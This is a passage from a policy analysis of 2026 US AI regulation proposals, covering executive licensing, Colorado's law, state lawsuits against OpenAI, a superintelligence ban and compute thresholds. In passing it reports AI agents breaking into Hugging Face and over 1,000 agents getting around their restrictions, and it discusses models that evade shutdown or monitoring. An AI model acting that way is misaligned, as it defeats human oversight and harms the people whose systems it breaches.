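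The administration says companies take part by choice. The June order expressly disclaims licensing, and the White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting AI model oversight, according to Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The unnamed official said the government turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to cooperate. It lifted most of them within three weeks, after the company had addressed the government's concerns. OpenAI agreed to a request.

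Much of this is legally correct. No licensing rule currently requires a developer to get permission before releasing a new model, though the MONITOR Act would create one. But the practical difference was small in June, when within hours Anthropic lost the ability to sell a model, and OpenAI waited for approval to launch one.

A lasting system is harder to prove. The detailed public record is mainly one directive and one request, both from the same month. ARI claimed in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases, but while the framework is secret, outsiders can't easily check whether later models needed approval. The simplest way for the administration to rebut Conner would be to publish the framework. "De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July. It plausibly describes what has happened since, but that has not been proven.

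### Speed and its price

The best argument for executive discretion is speed. The Commerce Department stopped two models within hours of sending a letter, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared, a slower process could have been disastrous. The FRONTIER Act would also allow a fast emergency order, but Congress hasn't passed the act.

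Rules set at the executive's discretion are also easier to adjust. The NSA can change its threshold after every new model, while changing a threshold written into a statute may take an act of Congress. Lutnick relaxed the controls on Anthropic step by step as he received assurances. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Engadget (*Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*) that it made sense to let operators of critical infrastructure find and fix flaws before a model's capabilities became widely available.

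The evidence on self-policing is mixed. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, though no law required it to hold the model back. But Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report from the next day that the company's executives had dismissed staff concerns about poorly supervised testing because they did not want to delay releases. Companies do sometimes restrain themselves against their commercial interests, but the public has little way of knowing when they fail to do so.

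The biggest weakness of the administration's approach is that companies have no published standard to meet. Anthropic already had an agreement with the Commerce Department to test its models before deployment, and the department still shut two of them down. The industry had counted heavily on Trump to regulate lightly, but by late June some in it longed for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Jain also warned that an opaque process leaves room for political misuse.

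Companies also have little chance of a quick appeal. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and judicial accountability. Export-control law also exempts most decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the department that had switched them off. A company in that position might accept conditions that a court would not have imposed, and outsiders would not know whether they were unreasonable.

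Voluntary rules can also put the companies that follow them at a disadvantage. OpenAI waited at least twelve days to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, and a rival that hadn't told the government its plans could have used that time to win customers. Hiring an auditor costs less than such a delay, but acting on an audit that finds problems might also mean postponing a launch. Microsoft and Amazon have not promised under the accord to hire an auditor or to act on an audit's findings. The government could reduce the disadvantage by threatening companies that don't take part, but the system would then no longer be voluntary.

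The Atlantic Council warns that companies could stop telling CAISI about problems if those disclosures can trigger a shutdown. It therefore recommends that the threshold for a review not depend on what a company volunteers. It also wants the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending public access to a model, and to send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

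These safeguards would cause very little delay, since officials who have good evidence of an emergency can write it down in an afternoon. The administration could adopt most of them without Congress, but the next president could drop them just as easily. The framework may become public before then. Lau and colleagues report that the incoming Democratic majorities have promised many investigations of AI companies and the administration. The majorities' committees will be able to subpoena the framework, though the White House could resist.

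## Regulating uses, companies or superintelligence itself

Some proposals focus on targets other than the most capable models, including employers that let software pick whom to interview, companies whose chatbots hurt someone, corporations that own too much of the industry, and superintelligence, which some sponsors think nobody should build.

### Rules for the people who use AI

The same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, but only the ranking can leave someone without a job. Supporters of use-based rules therefore want to regulate the hiring decision, whatever software is behind it. Such a rule doesn't go out of date when training methods improve, and it deals with harms that are already common.

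Colorado has the broadest state law on uses of AI. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) contrasts it with laws on frontier models and with narrow laws on things like companion chatbots and deepfakes. The state's 2024 law would have required annual impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Colorado repealed that law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

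Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers tools that process personal data and materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education, insurance, health care or public benefits. It largely exempts insurers and health-care providers that follow other rules.

Suppose a Denver hotel with forty employees buys a tool that scores applicants. The developer must tell the hotel the tool's purpose and known limitations, and the hotel must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If the tool misreads someone's work history and the manager rejects them because of a low score, the hotel has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant can then ask how to correct the facts and, where "commercially reasonable", get a review by a trained person who can overrule the result.

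The FRONTIER Act would not help a job applicant whom an AI hiring tool scored unfairly, even if the tool ran on a frontier model, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover unfair hiring scores.

But Colorado's law would not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because nobody was deciding on a job or a loan. Use-based rules also depend on users obeying them, and a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen won't. When misuse is deliberate, the developer is often the only party both able to prevent the harm and likely to follow the law, which is a strong reason to regulate some models before anyone uses them.

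Colorado's law also has no tiers and applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*). Small employers will therefore bear some of the cost, and the US Chamber of Commerce complained that the state had published no estimate of it (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The law covers employers, landlords and lenders across the state, but the legislature gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee.

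Colorado adopted the detailed rules on 19 November, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). But the state will not be able to enforce it at first. xAI sued over the 2024 law in April, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. A court order that both sides requested, which also covers the replacement law, bars the attorney general from pursuing violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's coming request for an injunction, or in the 14 days after that ruling. Rejected applicants can still sue under older discrimination laws.

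Narrower use-based laws are further along. Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" (making fake nude images of real people) has been in force since August. A federal court twice refused xAI's request to block it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Lau and colleagues reported that in September California passed laws requiring crisis protocols and outside child-safety audits for companion chatbots, and forbidding employers to leave firing decisions to AI alone.

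### Lawsuits after the harm

A state can also sue an AI company under laws that are not specific to AI. On 1 June Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT. The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Prosecutors had read conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the shooting.

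On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot reinforces delusions and has coached teenagers to harm themselves, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). None of the eight has a frontier AI law. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* quotes Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, as saying the states would not "hold our breath" for Congress. OpenAI says it has introduced age-specific protections and will keep improving its safeguards.

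Liability is attractive because nobody has to predict which models will be dangerous. Courts look at harm that has already happened, and a company with a cheap model can be sued as easily as one with an expensive model. Companies also choose their own precautions, which makes sense because they know their products best.

Lawsuits deter harm best when victims can show who caused it and the company can afford to pay. Harm to children from chatbots often meets these conditions, since there may be a record of the conversations and parents who want to sue. But proving that a chatbot caused a death can still be hard.

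They deter catastrophes much less well. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss to society is $5 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. A $2 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth its cost to society but not to shareholders. Larger damages awards would not fix this, because the company would already be bankrupt.

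Lawsuits are also slow. Florida sued OpenAI more than a year after the shooting, and the parties then argued about which court should hear the case. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported in September that a federal judge had returned it to state court. OpenAI may have replaced the model several times before there is a verdict. And a company can reduce its exposure to claims of deception by promising less, without making its product any safer.

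Uthmeier has since sought to restrict OpenAI's models before they are built. On 28 September he asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The eight other states want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Either order would in effect create an approval system for one company.

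If OpenAI and Google both planned to train a new model, the FRONTIER Act would let both begin but require each to have a verifier whose methods the Commerce Department had approved. Florida's order would make OpenAI wait for approval while Google went ahead. A judge in Highlands County might have to decide who counted as independent and what level of safety was sufficient, questions that Congress has struggled with all year. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion, so the order would matter most when the company wanted to resume.

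Uthmeier's motion could also lead other companies to disclose less, for fear that their statements will be used against them in court. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) reports that he relied on OpenAI's disclosures about escaped agents and on Altman's public call for a slowdown. Mandatory incident reports would weaken the incentive to stay quiet, because doing so would be illegal.

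### A charter for each company

Rep. Pramila Jayapal thinks the problem lies in how AI companies are owned and run. Her National AI Charter Act, a framework she released on 1 October and has not yet turned into a bill, would require every AI company to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast reports that a new agency would charter companies worth less than $1 billion, while larger ones would need approval from Congress.

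Jayapal's framework tries to change companies' incentives to cut corners. Audits can reveal corner-cutting to a board, but they leave those incentives in place. The framework would require executives to certify their company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, and an independent chief safety officer to report to a board that included a union representative and a public-interest advocate. A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both. Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework and compared it with the conditions that governments have long set for banks, pharmaceutical companies and nuclear plants.

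Jayapal's framework goes well beyond tiered oversight. Amazon, for example, runs a large cloud business and an online shop and develops its own AI models. If one of those models crossed the FRONTIER Act's threshold, Amazon would have to publish a framework and hire a verifier, but it could keep all three businesses. Under Jayapal's framework, it could keep its models only if it gave up both the cloud business and the shop.

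The FRONTIER Act would not normally cover a start-up worth $1.2 billion that adapts other companies' models for hospitals. The charter framework might require Congress to vote on whether such a start-up could exist, depending on whether it counts as an "AI company", a term the framework doesn't define.

Approval by Congress is the weakest part of the plan. The comparison with banks doesn't support it, because an agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, charters national banks. If Congress had to vote on every large AI company, each vote would create an opportunity for lobbying and political retaliation, and companies could wait years. The agency that Jayapal proposes for smaller companies could charter the large ones too.

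It is also unclear how much the forced separation would reduce catastrophic risk. Separation would limit the market power of companies like Amazon and Google, which may be good for other reasons, but an independent laboratory whose investors want quick growth still has plenty of reason to rush. The personal certifications and the chief safety officer address that pressure more directly, and Congress could add both to a frontier bill without breaking up any company.

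### A ban on superintelligence

Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to make it a crime to develop superintelligence. They would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models.

Fines, audits and lawsuits work only if people are still in charge after something goes wrong. If a system could permanently escape human control, the only useful rule would be one that stopped anybody from building it. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Sanders and Casar argue that companies are already losing control of weaker systems. They point out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had got around their restrictions, and they quote earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI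 and Anthropic to halt or pause development if it became too dangerous.

The difficulty is in defining what to ban. A summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions, and a system that met either would be illegal:

- It can equal or outdo people at mental work "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so.
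- It is capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by toppling or weakening the US government.

The first definition is too broad. Superintelligence is supposed to exceed human intelligence, but this wording only requires a system to match humans and doesn't specify which ones. Today's best models already match most people on a wide range of written work, so a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers products that millions of people use. The second definition is much closer to what the sponsors fear. But nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so regulators would have to infer that ability from narrower tests, such as whether a model evades shutdown.

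The bill itself may be more precise. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported in mid-September that the sponsors had not yet introduced it. In November, Crowell & Moring wrote that they had introduced it in both chambers in September, and listed different criteria, including a model's ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation and keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. These criteria are easier to test. But OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems, so if meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban would cover existing models.

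Precision matters because an individual could face 20 years in prison and a company could face the "corporate death penalty". Suppose a laboratory trains a model that it expects, in good faith, to fall short of the definition, but testing shows that the model meets it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the laboratory would report the results, and its verifier would judge whether the precautions were adequate. Under the ban, its staff might already have committed a crime, which would give them a strong reason not to run the test. A duty to report and shut down such a model, with immunity for those who did so promptly, would avoid this problem.

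Other proposed bans are conditional. A draft bill on data centers from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a statement by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. A conditional ban is easier to defend because the case for prohibition is that no one knows how to control such a system, and that could change.

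### Which of these fit with tiered oversight

Use-based rules are easily compatible with oversight of the most capable models, since they mostly bind different people and address different harms. California has both kinds of law. In Congress, Rep. Sara Jacobs co-sponsors the SAFE AI Act and has a separate bill to help federal agencies write rules for AI uses that contribute to violations of existing law, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bill to Hold AI Accountable* (2026). The two approaches compete only when someone proposes use-based rules as a replacement for model oversight, because use-based rules alone would not cover stolen weights or escaped models.

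Liability fits too, and the SAFE AI Act includes it. Trahan also has a bill that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. Congress would have to decide whether passing its audits protects a company from lawsuits. Colorado decided against such protection, and complying with its law is no defence under any other law. Colorado's choice seems right for frontier models as well, because an auditor can miss things.

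Court-ordered approval is harder to reconcile with a federal system. The exclusivity clause in the July FRONTIER Act restrains only federal officials, so a Florida judge could still stop a model that a federally licensed verifier had approved. A charter system could include tiered duties, but a frontier law doesn't need to break up companies or give Congress a veto over them.

A ban on superintelligence could serve as the top tier of an oversight system. It would depend on the lower tiers, because officials could not enforce it without knowing who was training large models and what those models could do. The pause that Sanders and Casar propose, however, is an alternative to tiered oversight. It would stop companies from building until the government had learned to supervise them, whereas tiered oversight lets them keep building in the meantime. A pause makes sense if the next few models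 could escape control before any rules are ready. If that is unlikely, it would delay useful systems for as long as it took to set up a new federal agency.

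## Which models and developers should be covered

Any law on frontier AI needs a test for who has to comply. A test that is too narrow leaves dangerous models without oversight, while one that is too broad makes hundreds of companies that could never cause a catastrophe write catastrophe plans. The laws and bills so far use some mix of training compute, revenue, spending and measured capability. On 4 December Anthropic disclosed that the most common test, a threshold of 10^26 operations, already does not cover some of the best models.

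### Compute, revenue and spending

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but the estimate leaves out the computation a model does after training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons about a question before answering and does better when it has more time to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. They add that dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one.

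Training compute is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to generate synthetic training data for it. The total is above 10^26 only if the compute used for synthetic data counts. Similar questions arise when a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, or when a model keeps learning after its release. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, and a company near the threshold has a strong incentive to choose the count that keeps it below.

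Revenue is a rough guide to how many people rely on a company's products and whether it can afford auditors. It has little to do with how dangerous the company's models are, since a laboratory can train a very capable model before selling anything. Companies also have some choice over how they record revenue. If customers pay $900 million for a model through a cloud provider that keeps half, the developer might report $900 million or $450 million, depending on the contract and the accounting rules. Only the higher figure exceeds the $500 million threshold in the state laws.

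Spending on AI development is better evidence that a company is trying to reach the frontier. It is also fairly hard to hide, because the FRONTIER Act counts the money whether a company treats it as an expense or as an investment. But the bill also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a company just under $1 billion could move up a tier by hiring more safety testers. This gives the company a small incentive not to hire them, which Congress could easily remove by excluding that spending.

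The AI Kill Switch Act combines two of these measures, with a test of $100 million in compute and $500 million in revenue. SB 1047's sponsors had added a $100 million cost test because critics complained that a fixed number of operations would cover more and more ordinary models as computing got cheaper. A dollar figure solves that problem because $100 million buys more operations each year. But if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing, a dollar figure is more likely than a fixed number of operations to leave those models uncovered.

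### Measured capability

A capability test measures what lawmakers care about, such as whether a model can break into a computer network. The classified cyber benchmark in the June executive order is one such test, and the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal proposal, also provides for designating models by capability.

The results depend heavily on how testers run the test. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that evaluators usually cap how much computing an AI agent can use, and that raising the cap changes the agent's measured ability. A model could therefore fall below a legal threshold when tested with little computing and above it when tested with more. The problem may be getting worse. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found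 that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Using capability to decide who is covered also gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one could bring them under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public currently relies on the big developers for much of what it knows about AI risk. A law could reduce the problem by having government staff run the tests, but they would still need some other way to decide which companies to test.

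In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, a measure somewhere between compute and capability. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would agree on a series of shared ceilings, set partly by loss, and each would stay below the next ceiling until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to go further.

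In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes the idea but thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

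OpenAI's models show the same thing more clearly. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, lists a loss of 0.876 and a capability score of 137 for GPT-4.5, and a loss of 0.902 and a score of 149 for o3. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart. Losses are also hard to compare between companies because they use different data and split text into pieces differently.

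Kaplan would rather combine tests of finished models with measures of how well the models evade monitoring and how much they contribute to AI research, and would give outside evaluators access to the laboratories. This seems a better basis than any single number for deciding what a company must do. But it is too elaborate for deciding which companies the law covers, because much of the evidence would come from inside companies not yet covered.

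### Frontier models below the threshold

Compute thresholds made the most sense while the best models kept getting bigger. The compute used to train leading models had grown four to five times a year for a decade. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold then under consideration, which they thought would reduce the risk of missing dangerous models.

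Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits rapid algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same computing. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of the models were well below that level and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Independent data fit this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

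This record covers only Anthropic, which McCandlish believes trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the threshold may catch more of their models. That is hard to check because most laboratories keep their training compute secret. Still, Anthropic makes some of the most capable models, and a test for frontier models is seriously flawed if it misses several of them.

The FRONTIER Act covers any company that has ever trained a model above 10^26 operations, and the word "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic has trained one. Even if it has, the bill's main duties apply only to models above that threshold. Anthropic would not have to include a model below the threshold in its safety framework, however capable it was, or publish a transparency report on it. If someone stole that model's weights, Anthropic would not have to report the theft, because the bill defines critical safety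 incidents in terms of frontier models.

The government could not use the bill's emergency order against a smaller model either. The exclusivity clause also covers only frontier models, so it would not protect the smaller model's developer. If officials thought a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations was about to cause a disaster, they would have to improvise with export controls, as they did with Fable 5.

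The states have the same difficulty because they use the same threshold. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. McCandlish blames reliance on the threshold of 10^26 operations, though outsiders can't confirm that without knowing how much compute was used to train the model.

### How later training counts

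Because the bill also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, some of these models could end up back over the line.

How many models would be covered depends partly on what Anthropic's figures include. If they cover every stage of training, the models are below the FRONTIER Act's threshold as well. If they cover only pretraining, the total training compute is P / (1 − s), where P is the pretraining compute and s is the share of the total used in later stages. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers in 2025 put that share at 10% to 20%, and many expected it to rise. At 20%, a model with 8.5 × 10^25 operations of pretraining would reach about 1.06 × 10^26 and be covered. A model with 5 × 10^25 would exceed the threshold only if later stages used more than half of the total.

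The count also builds up over a series of upgrades. Suppose a company trains a base model with 5 × 10^25 operations and upgrades it three times, using 2 × 10^25 each time. The total is 9 × 10^25 after the second upgrade and 1.1 × 10^26 after the third, at which point the model is covered. A new model trained from scratch with 9 × 10^25 operations would not be covered, even if it was better than all the others. A company could therefore avoid the law by starting again with a more efficient design.

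A developer might also have an AI system help with the design. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a covered model that discovers a more efficient architecture, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. The successor would not be a frontier model under the bill's definition, although this process is close to the kind of recursive self-improvement that worries Congress most.

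### A threshold that can only go up

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The estimate is uncertain, and progress could slow. But even if efficiency only tripled each year, the same result would take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year, a third of the threshold.

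The July bill lets the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and decide whether an increase is warranted.

This fits poorly with the rest of the section, which tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. An official who found in 2029 that models trained with 3 × 10^24 operations could help build biological weapons would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover them.

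The sponsors may have worried that an agency would keep expanding its own authority, or that the law would reach small firms as computing got cheaper. These concerns are reasonable, but Congress could address them better by setting a minimum below which the threshold can never go, or by requiring the Under Secretary to publish evidence of catastrophic risk before lowering it. The bill already delays any change for at least 180 days, which would give newly covered companies time to prepare.

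### Lowering the line to 10^25

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because it would cover more Claude models, and considers that reasonable. A company deserves some credit for requesting a rule that falls mainly on itself, although Anthropic may also be ready to comply sooner than its rivals.

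David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has twice attacked the lower threshold, 10^25 operations. In October he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that smaller firms and independent developers would bear costs that rich laboratories could easily absorb. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models.

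Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure weakened that comparison, at least for its own models. A threshold just below 10^27 would not cover most of the Claude models released this year. The claim about Silicon Valley also leaves out the other half of Anthropic's test, which few start-ups meet because it requires more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research.

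Sacks would have a stronger case if Congress lowered the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and changed nothing else, because the bill's lowest tier has no financial test. Far more models exceed 10^25 operations than 10^26, and many smaller developers could cross the lower threshold as computing gets cheaper. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be built with 10^25 in about fifteen months, so the lower threshold would soon have the same problem as the present one.

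### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering companies based on their size rather than the properties of their models, in a paper written before Ball joined the White House science office under Trump. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They count roughly five to ten American firms at the frontier.

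They argue partly that companies change more slowly than models. Legislators can track which firms spend a billion dollars a year on AI much more easily than which training method matters this month. American law already regulates banks and insurers as whole companies, because their products change constantly and a failure in one part of the firm can make the rest unsafe. Drug regulators approve individual products, but a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory, while a company can change an AI service at any time.

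Some dangers also have little to do with any particular model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm poorly, and a foreign government could steal it and build powerful models of its own. A company might also fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Two models that are fairly safe separately could be dangerous together. In one of the paper's examples, a highly capable agent has no secret information about biological weapons, but a weaker model in the same company does. Rules that cover only the capable agent would miss the weaker model.

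This approach would also simplify some of the duties. A law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new model", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. The FRONTIER Act leaves part of that definition to the Under Secretary, who must write criteria for when a modification is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in its systems, and sooner if it makes a decision likely to increase those abilities substantially. The company would have to report whether or not it called the result a new model.

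One objection is that a company could split its research among several subsidiaries, each spending $900 million. The paper argues that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. The FRONTIER Act already adds up the revenue and spending of affiliates, so this objection seems fairly weak.

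A much harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend very little. Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, and it applies to a spending test at least as strongly as to a compute threshold. If a $5 million model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, a law for billion-dollar companies would not cover its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, but they argue that in that case the biggest developers would still need special oversight and society would have to invest heavily in defences.

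That reply is partly right, because the largest companies will probably be the first to build models that pose new dangers, so watching them gives governments some warning. But the warning is useful only if someone acts on it before cheaper models pose the same dangers, and sixfold yearly gains in efficiency would leave little time. A model that costs $1 billion to train today could cost about $170 million in a year and $28 million in two, even if computing got no cheaper.

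### Four developers under five tests

Four imaginary developers show how much the choice of test matters.

- A rich laboratory spends $2 billion a year on AI and has no revenue. It has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $300 million in compute.
- A large firm earns $20 billion a year from AI and spends $8 billion a year developing it. Its best model is among the most capable in the world but took only 6 × 10^25 operations, which cost $120 million.
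- A start-up earns $30 million a year and spends $20 million. It downloads an open model that another company trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^23 more.
- A Chinese developer earns $300 million a year and spends $1.2 billion on AI research. It trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations for $80 million and publishes the weights.

| Test | Rich laboratory | Large firm | Start-up | Chinese developer |
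| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier only | Not covered | Perhaps, in the lowest tier | Not covered |
| State frontier laws | Lighter duties only | Not covered | Perhaps, with lighter duties | Not covered |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's draft | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered on paper |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered on paper |

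The FRONTIER Act does not cover the large firm, even though the firm has one of the best models in the world and spends enough to pass both of the bill's financial tests. The Act would apply only if the firm trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The rich laboratory must provide transparency and incident reports, but it needs no safety framework or auditor because it earns nothing. The Kill Switch Act covers the large firm but not the laboratory, even though the laboratory's model took more than three times as much compute as the firm's.

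The start-up may be covered because of how the FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning. The total includes "the original training run", and the text doesn't clearly require the same company to have carried it out. On a literal reading, the start-up's model took slightly more than 1.5 × 10^26 operations, so the start-up is a frontier developer even though it did less than a thousandth of the computing. A court might disagree, since the start-up never trained a model on that scale itself. Without a clearer definition, lowering the threshold to 10^25 could cover many ordinary businesses that adapt open models, including any that adapted the Chinese developer's. Congress could avoid this by counting only the developer's own computing, or by covering only expensive modifications, as SB 1047 did.

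The Chinese developer spends enough to be covered by two of the tests, but enforcing them would be difficult. The FRONTIER Act applies to companies operating in interstate or foreign commerce, and a similar clause could in principle cover a foreign company with American customers. But a company with no staff or assets in the United States could ignore a fine. Under any of the five tests, Americans who had already downloaded the weights would keep them, whatever happened to the developer.

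Anthropic's test and the Carnegie sample produce the same results in these cases, and both seem better than the July bill's. A spending test covers the rich laboratory and the large firm but exempts the start-up. Anthropic's revenue alternative also covers a company that sells a lot of AI but spends less on research, though Anthropic's compute threshold could still exclude a very efficient developer. The simplest fix for the FRONTIER Act would be to cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI, and to apply the Act's duties to that company's most capable models regardless of how much compute they took. Congress could keep 10^26 operations as an additional trigger for companies that spend less.

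## What incident reporting can and cannot reveal

Proposals for audits, licences and state laws differ widely, but nearly all would require developers to report serious failures. Developers see those failures first. If a model gets out of its test environment, the evidence is in the company's own logs, and a few narrow state reporting requirements aside, nobody outside the company has a right to know about it. Even a victim may not be able to tell whose model caused the damage.

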